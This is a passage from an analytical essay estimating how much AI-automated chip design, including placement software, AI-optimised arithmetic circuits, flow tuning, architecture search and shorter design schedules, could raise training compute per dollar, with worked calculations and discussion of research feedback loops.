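Most of these circuits have fixed macros, so the contest mainly measured the placement of standard cells. The exception in the 2005 set is bigblue3, which has 2,485 movable macros. RePlAce used 17% less wire than APlace on bigblue3, compared with 5% to 11% less on the other five circuits. One circuit is weak evidence, but it suggests that macro placement may have had more room for improvement.

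RePlAce also shows how yearly gains can continue while extra computing becomes less useful. Older programs of its type pushed components apart with the same strength setting across the whole chip, which lengthened wires even in regions with plenty of space. RePlAce pushes harder only where a region is too full. Cheng and colleagues report that this change reduced wirelength by 2.25% from the previous best results on versions of the contest circuits with movable macros. Adding a trial run and smaller steps at critical moments nearly tripled the running time and increased the reduction by about half a percentage point, to 2.73%.

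Later work is hard to fit into this record. *Accelerating Electrostatics-based Global* (Zhang and Sapatnekar, 2025) describes a faster method for computing the repelling forces. The method reduced the running time of ePlace-MS, a predecessor of RePlAce, by 32% and its wirelength by 1.0%. RePlAce had already improved on ePlace-MS's wirelength by more than that in 2018. But Zhang and Sapatnekar's main goal was speed, so the small change in wirelength may reflect that goal more than the difficulty of further improvement.

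Papers on macro placement still report much larger gains. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) describes C2FPlace, which searches many layouts at once and then adjusts the most important macros. Its layouts of the 2005 circuits used on average 18% less wire than those of *RollPlace*. Some of this gain only narrows a gap with older software. On adaptec4, C2FPlace used 33% less wire than *RollPlace*, but DREAMPlace used less than either. The final adjustment of important macros contributed only 0.31%, another sign that effort late in a single search adds little.

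None of these records measures the quality of a finished chip. In *The ISPD 2006 Placement Contest and Benchmark Suite*, Nam, Alpert and Villarrubia acknowledge criticism that the 2005 contest ignored whether a router could complete the wiring, and that the large amount of free space in its circuits favoured analytic placers. In a small test by Cheng and colleagues on four designs in a 28-nanometre process, RePlAce's layouts needed 2.4% less routed wire than those of a leading commercial tool from 2016. Those layouts differed only in the placement of standard cells, so the test doesn't show how academic and commercial software compared on macros.

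### Whether new chips renew the gains

The contest circuits have stayed the same since 2005 and 2006, but chip companies keep changing theirs, so easy improvements might become available again with each new design. A layout program tuned for an older process may need different settings on a newer one, where wiring becomes congested sooner. Stacked chips, which place one layer of circuitry on top of another, require choosing a layer for each block as well as a position. A new architecture includes blocks that nobody has laid out before.

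RePlAce's results show that gains can become large again when congestion starts to count. It reduced wirelength by only 2.0% on the 2005 and 2006 circuits, compared with the best earlier results. On two newer sets from 2012, its scores were 7% to 8% better than the previous best. Those scores include a congestion penalty of 3% for each percentage point by which the wiring exceeds the available space. On one of these circuits, the older ePlace method produced crowded spots that needed more than twice the available wiring space, while RePlAce reduced the excess to about 2%.

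But the advantage can be renewed on each new process without growing. Suppose that on every new process, human layouts have 20% more wire than necessary and automated layouts have 13% more. A company that uses the software then needs about 6% less wire each time than one that doesn't. The savings don't add up to 12% after two generations, because the second chip replaces the first. In Kokotajlo's terms, the yearly gains would be 6%, then zero.

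The advantage of automation would grow if the difficulty of laying out new chips increased more for people than for software. If human layouts of a stacked chip had 40% more wire than necessary, and automated ones still had only 13% more, the advantage would rise to 19%. This would be a real gain from automation even if the software had not improved, because the chip would be worse without it. But a gain every year would require the difficulty for people to keep rising. Google's widening margin could be a sign of this, but better software or less effort by the engineers could also explain it.

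Learning could also enlarge the advantage, since each generation adds new designs to the training data, and Goldie and colleagues report that training on more blocks improves AlphaChip's results. The gain per generation depends on how fast the collection of designs grows. Suppose every doubling of the number of training blocks improved layouts by 1%, and a company started with 20 blocks and added 20 more per generation. The first four gains would be 1%, 0.6%, 0.4% and 0.3%, and the gains would total about 3.5% after ten generations. To gain 1% every generation, the company would have to double its collection each time, which would require more than 20,000 blocks after ten generations.

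## Gains from automating other parts of chip design

Even if the gains from better layouts fade, automating other stages of chip design could keep raising training compute per dollar. Companies already apply machine learning to the arithmetic circuits inside accelerators, to layout software settings and, more tentatively, to architecture. Most published figures come from companies describing their own chips or tools, and many omit the baseline or the quantity measured.

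### Arithmetic circuits

The most detailed recent case is Jalapeño, an accelerator for inference (running finished models rather than training them). OpenAI designed the chip, and Broadcom turned the design into silicon. OpenAI used its language models to look for better versions of the arithmetic circuits. This work changes the netlist, so its gains are separate from those of a better floorplan.

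OpenAI presented five comparisons with human designs at Hot Chips 2026, a processor conference, and Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists all five. BF16, FP4 and FP32 are number formats of 16, 4 and 32 bits. A dot-product block multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the results, an accumulator keeps a running sum, and a SIMD unit applies one operation to many numbers at once.

| Part of the chip | Improvement | Quantity |
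|---|---|---|
| BF16 multiplier | 56% | PPA, formula not given |
| FP4 dot-product block | 21% | PPA, formula not given |
| FP32 accumulator | 10% | PPA, formula not given |
| Matrix unit | 10% | area |
| SIMD unit | 8% | area |

ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a slide-by-slide account of the talk, also describes the 56% as a measured gain in PPA (power, performance and area). Neither report explains how OpenAI combined these three quantities into one percentage.

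OpenAI later described a redesigned multiplier that needed about 15% less cell area and delivered its result after one clock cycle instead of two. Multiplying area by delay gives 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425, a reduction of about 57%, which is close to the reported 56%. This may be a coincidence, since OpenAI does not say that the two figures describe the same circuit. If they do, the 56% is weak evidence of higher throughput. A two-cycle multiplier can usually start a new multiplication every cycle, so halving the delay doesn't double the number of multiplications per second.

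The same account gives savings in standard-cell area of about 10% in the matrix unit and 13% in the vector unit, which appears to be another name for the SIMD unit. The 13% is higher than the earlier 8%, possibly because standard-cell area excludes memories. If standard cells filled about 60% of the unit, shrinking them by 13% would shrink the whole unit by about 8%. OpenAI says the design team estimated these savings. It also says that tests on the finished chip proved the optimisations, which presumably means only that the new circuits work, since nobody would have manufactured the human versions for comparison.

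Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that the savings apply to individual logic blocks, not to the whole chip. If a training chip had the same 10% saving in units that filled half of its die, the designers would gain 5% of the die. Filling that space with more arithmetic units would raise compute per dollar by about 1.7% under the middle assumptions used earlier for a smaller die. OpenAI did use some of the space to fit more computing performance into the chip, according to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). Tom's Hardware adds that the better circuits allowed some circuitry to fit into a block of the floorplan that would otherwise have been too small.

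OpenAI's work with AMD is more relevant to training because it involves graphics processors. OpenAI reports PPA improvements of up to 14% over heavily optimised circuits in AMD's flagship graphics processor, and single-digit percentage improvements in key blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU. The model rewrote the code that describes the circuits, then used Synopsys software to check that each new version behaved like the old one. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing, so its engineers evidently trust them. But 14% is the best result, and it again measures an undefined combination of quantities.

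OpenAI also describes the result as about a year of progress achieved in less than five months. If so, AMD's engineers would have found comparable improvements within a year, and the model brought them forward by about seven months. The advantage would grow only if the model kept up the faster pace on circuits it had already improved.

Nvidia and Google made similar claims earlier. Nvidia reported in 2022 that PrefixRL, a reinforcement-learning program, had designed a 64-bit adder 25% smaller than an equally fast one from a commercial tool. Nvidia's H100 generation contains nearly 13,000 circuits designed by machine learning, but they are a small part of the chip. If each had 5,000 transistors, together they would account for less than 0.1% of the H100's 80 billion.

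In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from a TPU arithmetic circuit used for matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve is a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and an automatic test selects the best versions. Google DeepMind gave no percentage for the improvement and acknowledged that the synthesis software used later in the design process had independently found the same one, so the finished chip probably gained nothing from AlphaEvolve's change.

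### Tuning the whole flow

Synopsys and Cadence, two of the largest suppliers of chip-design software, sell programs that adjust the settings of their other tools. Engineers supply a design, constraints, and targets for speed, power and area. The program runs synthesis and layout many times, using the results of earlier runs to choose the settings for later ones. Synopsys's version, DSO.ai, covers synthesis, floorplanning and place and route, according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys adds generative AI for chip development with Synopsys.ai Copilot design software*.

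Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that Synopsys claims power reductions of up to 25% and more than threefold gains in productivity. These are a vendor's figures, given without a baseline. Macro placement can't explain a 25% saving, since even scrambling the macros raised power by at most 6.5% in Cheng and colleagues' tests. Most of the saving must have come from other choices, such as which gates the synthesis program selected, or from comparison with a design that nobody had tuned carefully.

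These tools are now common. DSO.ai has contributed to more than 100 chips that reached production, and Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that by 2024 Synopsys and Cadence had together announced hundreds of designs made with their AI tools. A company that already uses such a tool already has much of this gain. It also can't simply add the gain from a better floorplan, because DSO.ai adjusts the floorplan too. The gain from Nvidia's AutoDMP overlaps in the same way, because AutoDMP is itself a macro placer.

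Some automation saves engineers time without improving the chip. Markov, the critic of AlphaChip, gives the example of the metal network that distributes power. Engineers often describe its geometry in ordinary language, and turning this into a formal description used to take a couple of days. With AI it takes a couple of hours, but the power network is the same.

### Architecture

Changes to architecture can improve a chip by a factor of two or more. OpenAI reports that its Jalapeño chip delivered 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 when running three open language models. That comparison uses each chip's rated power and covers only inference. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) benchmarked Jalapeño in OpenAI's laboratories and also rank it above Nvidia's Blackwell generation in *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

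Circuits that are 10% smaller can't account for an advantage of 50% to 90%. OpenAI attributes the advantage to designing the chip, memory, network and software around language models. Jalapeño has 64 slices, each with its own portion of memory, and a special network that delivers data to the arithmetic units when they need it. Its memory bandwidth is 15.4 terabytes per second, nearly twice that of each processor in a GB300 system. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI has not credited AI with inventing this architecture. The largest gain on the chip therefore came from a stage that people still controlled.

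Ordinary engineering also produced a larger improvement than most of the AI-designed circuits did. A revised version of Jalapeño delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than the first one, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*.

Experiments in automating architecture have produced smaller gains so far. ArchAgent, a University of California, Berkeley system built on AlphaEvolve, designs rules for which data a processor should remove from its cache when it needs space. In two days it found a rule that, on recordings of Google's workloads, let processors complete 5.3% more instructions per clock cycle than the best earlier rule. Tom's Hardware reports that ArchAgent needed 18 days to gain 0.9% on an older, heavily studied benchmark. The gain per day of search was about fifty times as large on Google's workloads. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, but a difference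 like this would be expected if human researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on the older one.

OpenAI tested whether newer language models are better at this kind of work. It gave five models the code of two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, and asked them to increase the number of instructions completed per second. Designs that failed a correctness check scored zero. With equal budgets, the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored highest on both processors. All five models did better when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they modified an existing one.

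These results suggest that better AI models can find improvements that older ones missed, which would slow any decline in yearly gains. But the tests allowed a design to use up to 16 times the original area. A processor that doubled its speed by using ten times the area would do well in the test but provide much less computation per dollar. OpenAI also acknowledges that models starting from written requirements could leave out features of the original processors, such as some instructions, which may explain part of their advantage.

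The most ambitious claim is for Redwood, an accelerator from the company Architect Labs. Two people wrote the specification, and the company says that its AI then generated and verified the logic and wrote the firmware, all in under two weeks. Architect Labs claims 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. However, the design has not been sent for manufacture. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and the 3.4 figure is a projection for a chip made by Samsung. A data-centre accelerator would also be much harder to beat.

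### Where past growth came from

Layout gains are small compared with the other sources of past progress. At Hot Chips in 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, attributed a thousandfold increase in the inference performance of a single Nvidia chip over about ten years to four causes. The last column gives each cause's share of the growth on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling counts equally.

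| Cause | Factor | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 40% |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5 | 37% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 13% |
| Skipping multiplications by zero (sparsity) | 2 | 10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% |

Specialised instructions help because a processor uses energy and time to fetch and decode every instruction. If one instruction starts a block of matrix arithmetic, the chip does this once instead of once per multiplication. Shorter numbers also help, and they shrink multipliers more than proportionally because a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes each number a quarter as long and each multiplier about a sixteenth as large.

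Dally's list does not include layout, and any contribution it made is included in the other factors. Placement software shortened wires on the contest circuits discussed earlier by about 1% a year. Ten years at that rate would shorten them by about 10%, which would raise compute per dollar by less than 1% under the middle assumptions of the earlier cost calculation. Even Kokotajlo's complete series, a factor of 1.21, would be less than 3% of the growth in the table.

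Dally's figures describe peak speed in inference, so they overstate the progress in training compute per dollar. The factor of 16 from shorter formats would be 4 under Epoch AI's measure of chip performance, which multiplies operations by the length of the numbers. The figures also don't account for the rising price and power use of the chips.

*Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, estimates the contribution of the manufacturing process separately. It divides a program's running time into three shares, limited by memory bandwidth (r_b), by arithmetic (r_c) and by other delays (r_l), and divides each share by the speedup s that a new process gives it:

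speedup = 1 ÷ (r_b ÷ s_b + r_c ÷ s_c + r_l ÷ s_l).

For a large language model, the shares are about 0.26, 0.64 and 0.10. Moving the same architecture from a 12-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one makes arithmetic up to 14.5 times faster on a die of the same size. The model leaves memory bandwidth unchanged, and if the remaining delays shrink by a factor of 2.6, the result is

1 ÷ (0.26 + 0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 2.9.

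The model tends to overestimate speedups. It predicted that Nvidia's A100 would run the language model BERT 2.3 times as fast as the older V100, and a recommendation model 1.8 times as fast. The measured values were 2.1 and 1.2.

The formula also applies to improvements in circuits and layout. Even if arithmetic took no time, the program in this example would run only about 3.3 times as fast, because memory and other delays would take as long as before. Designers can exceed this limit only by also improving the memory system, which is largely an architectural decision.

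### Whether many stages add up to lasting growth

Automation could matter more than any single stage suggests, mainly because gains in different stages multiply. If five stages each followed Kokotajlo's series, compute per dollar would eventually rise by a factor of 1.214⁵, or about 2.6. That equals nearly two and a half years of the 49% trend, compared with half a year for floorplanning alone.

Progress would also look steadier if the stages started at different times. Suppose designers began automating one new stage each year. The total yearly gain would rise from 10% in the first year to about 21% in the fifth, even though the gain from each stage halved each year. With no new stage to start in the sixth year, the total would drop to 10%, then to 5% in the seventh. Automating new stages can therefore hide diminishing returns until no new stages remain.

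The example greatly overstates the gains. By the earlier estimates, 6% less wire raises compute per dollar by about 0.5%, and smaller arithmetic units raise it by 1.7%. Five gains of 1.7% compound to less than 9%. Gains in separate stages can also overlap, because better circuits that free some space and relieve crowded wiring leave less for a better floorplan to fix.

Writing software is another stage that can be automated, and better programs raise utilisation. OpenAI reports that, for selected parts of an open model on the Jalapeño chip, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. If those parts took half of the running time, the whole model would run about 20% to 29% faster. This is much more than any layout gain, but Jalapeño was a new chip, so its existing code had little time to mature. Utilisation also cannot exceed 100%, so a chip that reaches 40% of its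 peak speed can improve by a factor of 2.5 at most.

Other sources of past growth have similar limits. Jalapeño performs 3.4 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 13.4 × 10^15 with 4-bit numbers, so halving the number of bits nearly quadrupled the speed. But two more halvings would leave only one bit, and Tom's Hardware cautions that even 4 bits may be too few for training. The share of transistors doing useful arithmetic cannot exceed 100%, as one commenter who answered Kokotajlo argued.

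In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Fuchs and Wentzlaff used the specifications of thousands of chips to estimate how much of the improvement in specialised processors came from better transistors and how much from better design. In mature applications such as Bitcoin mining, most of the improvement came from better transistors. There are a limited number of ways to arrange a fixed computation on a fixed number of transistors, so they expected the returns from specialisation to diminish as transistor counts grew more slowly.

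*Defying Moore* is more optimistic about AI chips. It describes Galileo, an architecture made of many identical tiles, each with its own arithmetic units and a share of the memory. A small programmable core in each tile sends data to the tiles that will need it, so they don't have to request it. Galileo also omits features of graphics processors that AI doesn't need, such as 64-bit arithmetic. *Defying Moore* concludes that a 12-nanometre Galileo could outperform Nvidia's A100 and H100, which use much newer processes.

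The article estimates that moving from 12 to 5 nanometres makes a language model run about 2.6 times as fast. If a 12-nanometre Galileo matched the H100, its architecture would therefore have to be about 2.6 times as good as the H100's. This estimate comes from modelling and simulation, and Nvidia has since changed its designs, so some of the room for improvement may be gone. The estimate is compatible with the accelerator wall, because Fuchs and Wentzlaff's limit applies to a fixed task and graphics processors may not yet have been close to it. New kinds of AI model can also create more room for improvement by making an old architecture a poor fit.

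If better architecture could still improve AI chips by a factor of 10, the upper limit that the commenter suggested, growth of 10% a year would exhaust the gains in 24 years, and growth of 49% a year would exhaust them in less than six. With the factor of four that Hatfield-Dodds estimated for Google's chips, the times would be about 15 years and 3.5 years. Automated architecture could thus contribute modest gains for a long time, but experiments haven't yet shown that AI can find improvements of this size on a chip used for training. So far, they have produced a better cache rule, two small processors and an untested projection for Redwood.

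## Shorter design times and their effect on AI forecasts

Better layouts, circuits and architectures increase the training compute per dollar that a chip provides once it is on sale. Automation could also put the chip on sale sooner. Two people who replied to Kokotajlo in 2021 thought AlphaChip's speed (hours per block instead of months) mattered more than the quality of its layouts. Kokotajlo supposed that production, not design, limited the supply of better chips.

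### What a month is worth

Epoch AI's trend of 49% a year gives a rough price for time. If a chip goes on sale in June instead of July, June's buyers get the performance per dollar that the trend would have offered them a month later. The value of arriving m months early is therefore

1.49^(m ÷ 12) − 1.

Launching a chip one month earlier is worth a 3.4% gain in training compute per dollar. Launching it six months earlier is worth 22%, about as much as Kokotajlo's whole series. The earlier middle-case estimate for 6% less wire was a gain of only 0.5%. A program that brought the launch forward by five days would be worth as much, even if its layouts were no better than before.

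How long the advantage lasts depends on the chips that follow. If one chip arrives six months early and its successor arrives on the usual date, buyers are 22% ahead for six months and then lose the advantage. If every later chip is also six months early, buyers stay 22% ahead, but chips improve no faster than before.

A permanently shorter interval between chips has a much larger effect. Suppose a company launches a new generation every two years, each 2.2 times as good as the last, which matches the 49% trend. If it cuts the interval to 18 months and each generation improves as much as before, it launches four generations in six years instead of three. Growth rises to 70% a year, and after six years the company's chips are 2.2 times as good as they would have been.

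Even if chips improved by 70% a year, AI timelines would change by months rather than years, because most of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute comes from other sources. With the same spending plans, training compute would grow about 5.7-fold a year, and a developer would reach in 4.6 years the amount that would otherwise take five.

The calculation also assumes that a chip generation designed in 18 months improves as much as one designed in 24. That is plausible only if designers already have a backlog of good ideas. If shorter design times don't speed up new ideas and manufacturing processes, launching chips more often divides the same progress into smaller steps. Manufacturing processes probably aren't the main limit, since Dally attributed only a small part of Nvidia's progress to them. But the larger contributions, such as shorter number formats, came from ideas that people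 first had to think of and test.

### How much of the schedule is floorplanning

Published surveys of chip projects don't seem to report the share of the schedule that floorplanning takes. They do report the share for verification, which is checking that a design behaves correctly. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with 604 participants, found that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule. The share has barely changed since 2018, when Siemens' *IC/ASIC Resource Trends* put it at 53%. The other half includes floorplanning, architecture, logic design and the rest of the layout work.

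The table shows what a company would gain by eliminating floorplanning time completely from an 18-month project. The shares are assumptions.

| Floorplanning's share of the schedule | Time saved | Value at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 months | 3% |
| 10% | 1.8 months | 6% |
| 20% | 3.6 months | 13% |

These are upper limits, because much of the work overlaps. While one team arranges the blocks, others are still testing the logic and changing the netlist, so a floorplan that is ready in six hours may have to wait for the final circuit. Engineers also work on many blocks at once, so time saved on one block doesn't shorten the chip's schedule by the same amount. Fast floorplanning probably helps most near the end of a project, when a late change to the netlist would otherwise force people to redo weeks of layout.

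Much of this speed is available without AlphaChip. In the open tests above, Cadence's commercial placer and the human experts each finished every design within hours. Those designs were smaller than many commercial blocks, and the experts didn't have to satisfy a production team. Still, a company that already uses such a placer can't expect to save months by buying another one.

Errors can delay a chip far more than slow floorplanning can. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of respondents who design chips for manufacture had first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough to go into production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024. Assuming that a second version takes four months, avoiding it is worth 14%, which is more than eliminating floorplanning would be worth even if floorplanning took a fifth of the schedule.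 Siemens EDA sells verification software, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious, but even the 2024 figure means that most chips needed more than one attempt.

The engineer who answered Kokotajlo did not expect verification to be automated within ten years. Halfway through that period, 82.8% of participants in Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) report using AI for verification beyond pilot projects, mainly to find the causes of errors and to write tests. Only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated into their work.

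The engineer doubted that saved time would lead to earlier launches because the industry works on a cycle of one or two years. The engineer expected a month saved on verification to go into improving the design or running more simulations, which would make the chip better instead of earlier, but thought that cutting a year to six months might be worth paying for. A company that uses the month this way presumably expects to gain at least as much from the extra work as from an earlier launch.

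Automating the logic design could save more time than automating the floorplan. The start-up Cognichip claims that one engineer using its software took ten days to turn a customer's specification into tested logic, compared with about 20 weeks for a full team. If the chip launched earlier by the full time saved, training compute per dollar would gain about 15%. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* notes that the customer had already written a 55-page specification and that Cognichip has not disclosed how complex the design was.

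Cognichip's software tries to predict a design's speed and power before layout, but does not do floorplanning or routing itself. The aim is to keep engineers from having to change the logic after layout because a design meant to run at 1 GHz reaches only 800 MHz. The company puts its prediction error at about 10%, measured against estimates made before routing. That is large compared with most of the layout gains in published tests, but the predictions may be accurate enough to identify a design that would miss its target by 20%.

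### Jalapeño's nine months

The best-known evidence that AI shortens a whole chip project comes from Jalapeño, the inference chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) says the chip took nine months from initial design to tapeout, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of its kind. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from the first hiring for the team in mid-2024 to tapeout in November 2025. The two figures can both be right, since a new team has to do a lot of planning before it starts designing.

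The usual design time is equally uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* says that designing such a chip from scratch typically takes 18 to 24 months, while HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from concept to tapeout. Nine months is 9 to 15 months shorter than the first range, and 16 months is 8 to 20 months shorter than the second. At a growth rate of 49% a year, saving even eight months would be worth a 30% gain.

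How much of this was due to AI is unknown. OpenAI credits its models with speeding up parts of the design, but also credits Broadcom's experience and close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers. Tom's Hardware adds that Broadcom reuses a lot of its logic from one customer's chip to the next. Shan and colleagues regard the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but also mention heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. A company with these advantages might have finished early without AI. No published account gives the time spent on floorplanning.

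Chen (2026) predicts in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* that schedules like Jalapeño's will become normal. Chen, an architect at the AI chip company Tenstorrent, says design problems that used to take weeks to fix now often take days, and expects many advanced chips to need only six to nine months. This is an informed opinion, but Chen gives no measurements.

### From tapeout to data centre

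A chip that is designed quickly can still take a long time to deliver. OpenAI plans to deploy the first Jalapeño chips by the end of 2026, about 13 months after tapeout. Shan and colleagues report that production will grow gradually during 2027, with most output scheduled for the end of that year. Most of the chips will therefore arrive about two years after tapeout, which is longer than the design took on either count.

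Nvidia's Rubin processor taped out in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño, but systems containing it were starting to reach customers in August 2026. Rubin will reach large-scale use perhaps a year before Jalapeño, possibly because Nvidia has more experience of mass production and may have reserved memory and factory capacity long in advance. Faster design would do little to close that gap.

OpenAI used some of the wait for further design work, much as the engineer had predicted. By August 2026 the more efficient revision of the chip was already in the factory.

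Better chip designs are still useful when memory and power are scarce. Shan and colleagues say that electrical power, not money, currently limits OpenAI, so it gains from getting a more efficient design sooner. But the new chip replaces an older one that would have used the same scarce memory and power, so it raises the performance of each accelerator without increasing the number of accelerators. Kokotajlo's premise is therefore right about the number of accelerators but partly wrong about their performance. Chen is much more optimistic about design times, but also expects faster design to expose production limits sooner.

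### Chips for each kind of model

Hatfield-Dodds argued in 2021 that designing chips faster would matter because it would shorten the wait between a new kind of AI model and a chip that suits it. By his figures, specialisation had already made graphics processors 5 to 10 times as fast as general-purpose processors at deep learning, and Google's TPUs 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors Google had used before. If the next important type of model runs badly on existing chips, a suitable chip could bring another gain of this kind, far larger than any gain from a better floorplan.

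The wait matters because a model type may not last. Suppose one stays in wide use for three years, and a custom chip for it takes a year to produce after tapeout. If design takes 18 months, the chip is useful for only six months. Nine months of design leaves 15 months of use, and a week leaves almost two years. In this example, design time determines whether the chip is worth making.

Lower design costs would also help. A custom chip pays for itself if

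N × C × (1 − 1 ÷ s) > F,

where N is the number of ordinary accelerators it would replace, C is the lifetime cost of each, s is how many times as much work the custom chip does per dollar, and F is the cost of designing it. For the invented $40,000 accelerator, a chip that does 1.5 times as much work per dollar and costs $500 million to design has to replace 37,500 accelerators. If automation cut the design cost to $50 million, 3,750 would be enough. The cost can't fall to zero, because the company still has to pay for masks and testing.

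The need for new software has also long discouraged companies from making new chips. AI may be removing this obstacle. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's coding system quickly got several outside models running on Jalapeño, and that throughput more than doubled at some settings in under two weeks.

The main reply to the custom-chip argument is that AI accelerators are already specialised. Hatfield-Dodds himself saw limited room for improvement on existing tasks, so a chip designed for another conventional language model can improve on existing hardware much less than the first TPU could.

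Jalapeño supports this reply. OpenAI designed it unusually quickly and knew its own models in detail, but still built a chip that runs language models in general. According to Shan and colleagues, it decided against separate chips for reading a prompt and for writing the answer, because the balance between the two kinds of work keeps changing. A company that could design a chip in a week might choose differently. But as long as production takes a year or more, a company designing a narrowly specialised chip would still have to guess what models will look like when it arrives.

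### Ricursive Intelligence

The AlphaChip article's lead authors, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, have founded Ricursive Intelligence to speed up chip design. When the company launched with $35 million from investors, Goldie said that the "multi-year chip design process is holding back the field" (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). The company wants to automate every stage of design, so that AI models design better chips and the chips train better models. It also predicts a "Cambrian explosion of custom silicon". Infobae reports that it raised a further $300 million within months, at a valuation of $4 billion, from investors including Nvidia.

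Goldie's case for custom chips resembles Hatfield-Dodds's. She argues that a company that needs six months to two years for each design must choose its projects very carefully, but if it could design a chip in a week, it could make special ones for uses such as spacecraft or augmented reality. The founders say their software arranges a whole chip at once instead of dividing it into dozens of blocks. This could in principle find better layouts, because the boundaries between blocks rule out some arrangements before the search begins, but it also makes the search much larger.

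So far the public evidence consists mainly of the founders' work at Google. According to Infobae, Ricursive has announced no new contracts with manufacturers and no dates for mass production. AlphaChip shortened only one step of chip design, so its record is weak evidence that a whole chip could be designed in a week, which would also require automating logic design and verification. Some well-informed investors evidently consider the plan possible, and Nvidia can presumably judge it better than most, but a stake in a start-up is also a cheap way to monitor a possible competitor or supplier.

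Goldie expects demand for computation to grow at least 10,000-fold in five years, and argues that more efficient chips must meet part of it because nobody wants to build 10,000 times as many data centres. At 49% a year, performance per dollar would rise about sevenfold over those five years. Even if more frequent chip releases raised growth to 70% a year, the increase would be 14-fold. In either case, most of the added demand would have to be met in some other way or go unmet.

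### Hardware research as a feedback loop

Forecasters who study what happens when AI improves AI treat chip design as one of several feedback loops. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) distinguishes three. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods and other programs. In the chip technology loop, AI improves chip technology, which includes all research and design at companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and chips.

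The feedback loops differ in how long an improvement takes to produce better AI. Forethought puts the main delay for software at about three months, the time needed to train a new model. New chip technology takes many months to reach factories and produce a useful stock of chips, and new factories take years to build. Forethought also expects AI to automate chip research more gradually than software research, because chip research involves more varied tasks and has less training data available online.

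Forethought quotes guesses from interviews that an AI chip designer thinking 100 times as fast as people might raise operations per dollar by a factor of 1.5 to 4 within a year. The lower guess roughly matches the existing trend, so it is a speed-up only if it comes on top of that trend. Forethought interprets the range as hardware progress two to four times as fast as before. That is far less than the 100-fold increase in thinking speed, presumably because experiments, tools and factories would still take time.

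### Returns to hardware research

Whether a loop accelerates depends on how much progress extra research produces. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) measure this with r, the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 4, doubling the effort makes chips 2⁴, or 16, times as good. AI researchers running on those chips could then do far more work for the same money, so the next doubling of effort would come sooner. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the loop slows down.

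The researchers' estimate for chip technology starts from an r of about 5 for all spending on hardware research. Human thinking accounts for perhaps 60% of that spending, which reduces r to 3. They then double r to 6 because better chips let developers train more capable models as well as run more copies. They lower it to 4 because the easiest discoveries come first, and suggest a further cut because some experts believe that chips are approaching physical limits. They put the chance that this loop alone would accelerate at about 65%, ignoring regulation and other human obstacles. They call their work a rough research note, and several of the adjustments rest largely on judgement.

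An r this high may seem to conflict with the best-known finding about Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), an article on an earlier draft, gives the annual fall in research productivity as 6.8%.

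The two results are consistent. At 6.8% a year, productivity takes about 42 years to fall by a factor of 18. If density doubled every two years, it doubled 21 times in that period, while the number of researchers doubled only about 4.2 times. Dividing 21 by 4.2 gives an r of 5, meaning that each doubling of the research force still produced five doublings of density, even though each researcher achieved much less than before.

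These figures also imply that gains shrink much more slowly than Kokotajlo expected for floorplanning. With a constant number of researchers, growth in density would have slowed by about 13% each time density doubled. In Kokotajlo's series, the gain halves after an improvement of only 10%. Researchers across the chip field can keep finding new things to improve, such as transistors, materials and architectures, whereas floorplanning researchers have to keep improving the same step.

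### Why a bounded gain can't sustain acceleration

Consider a loop in which better floorplans make computation cheaper, and the extra computation produces still better floorplans. Let the first gain in compute per dollar be g, and let each gain lead to another that is k times as large. If k is below 1, the total is

g + k·g + k²·g + … = g ÷ (1 − k).

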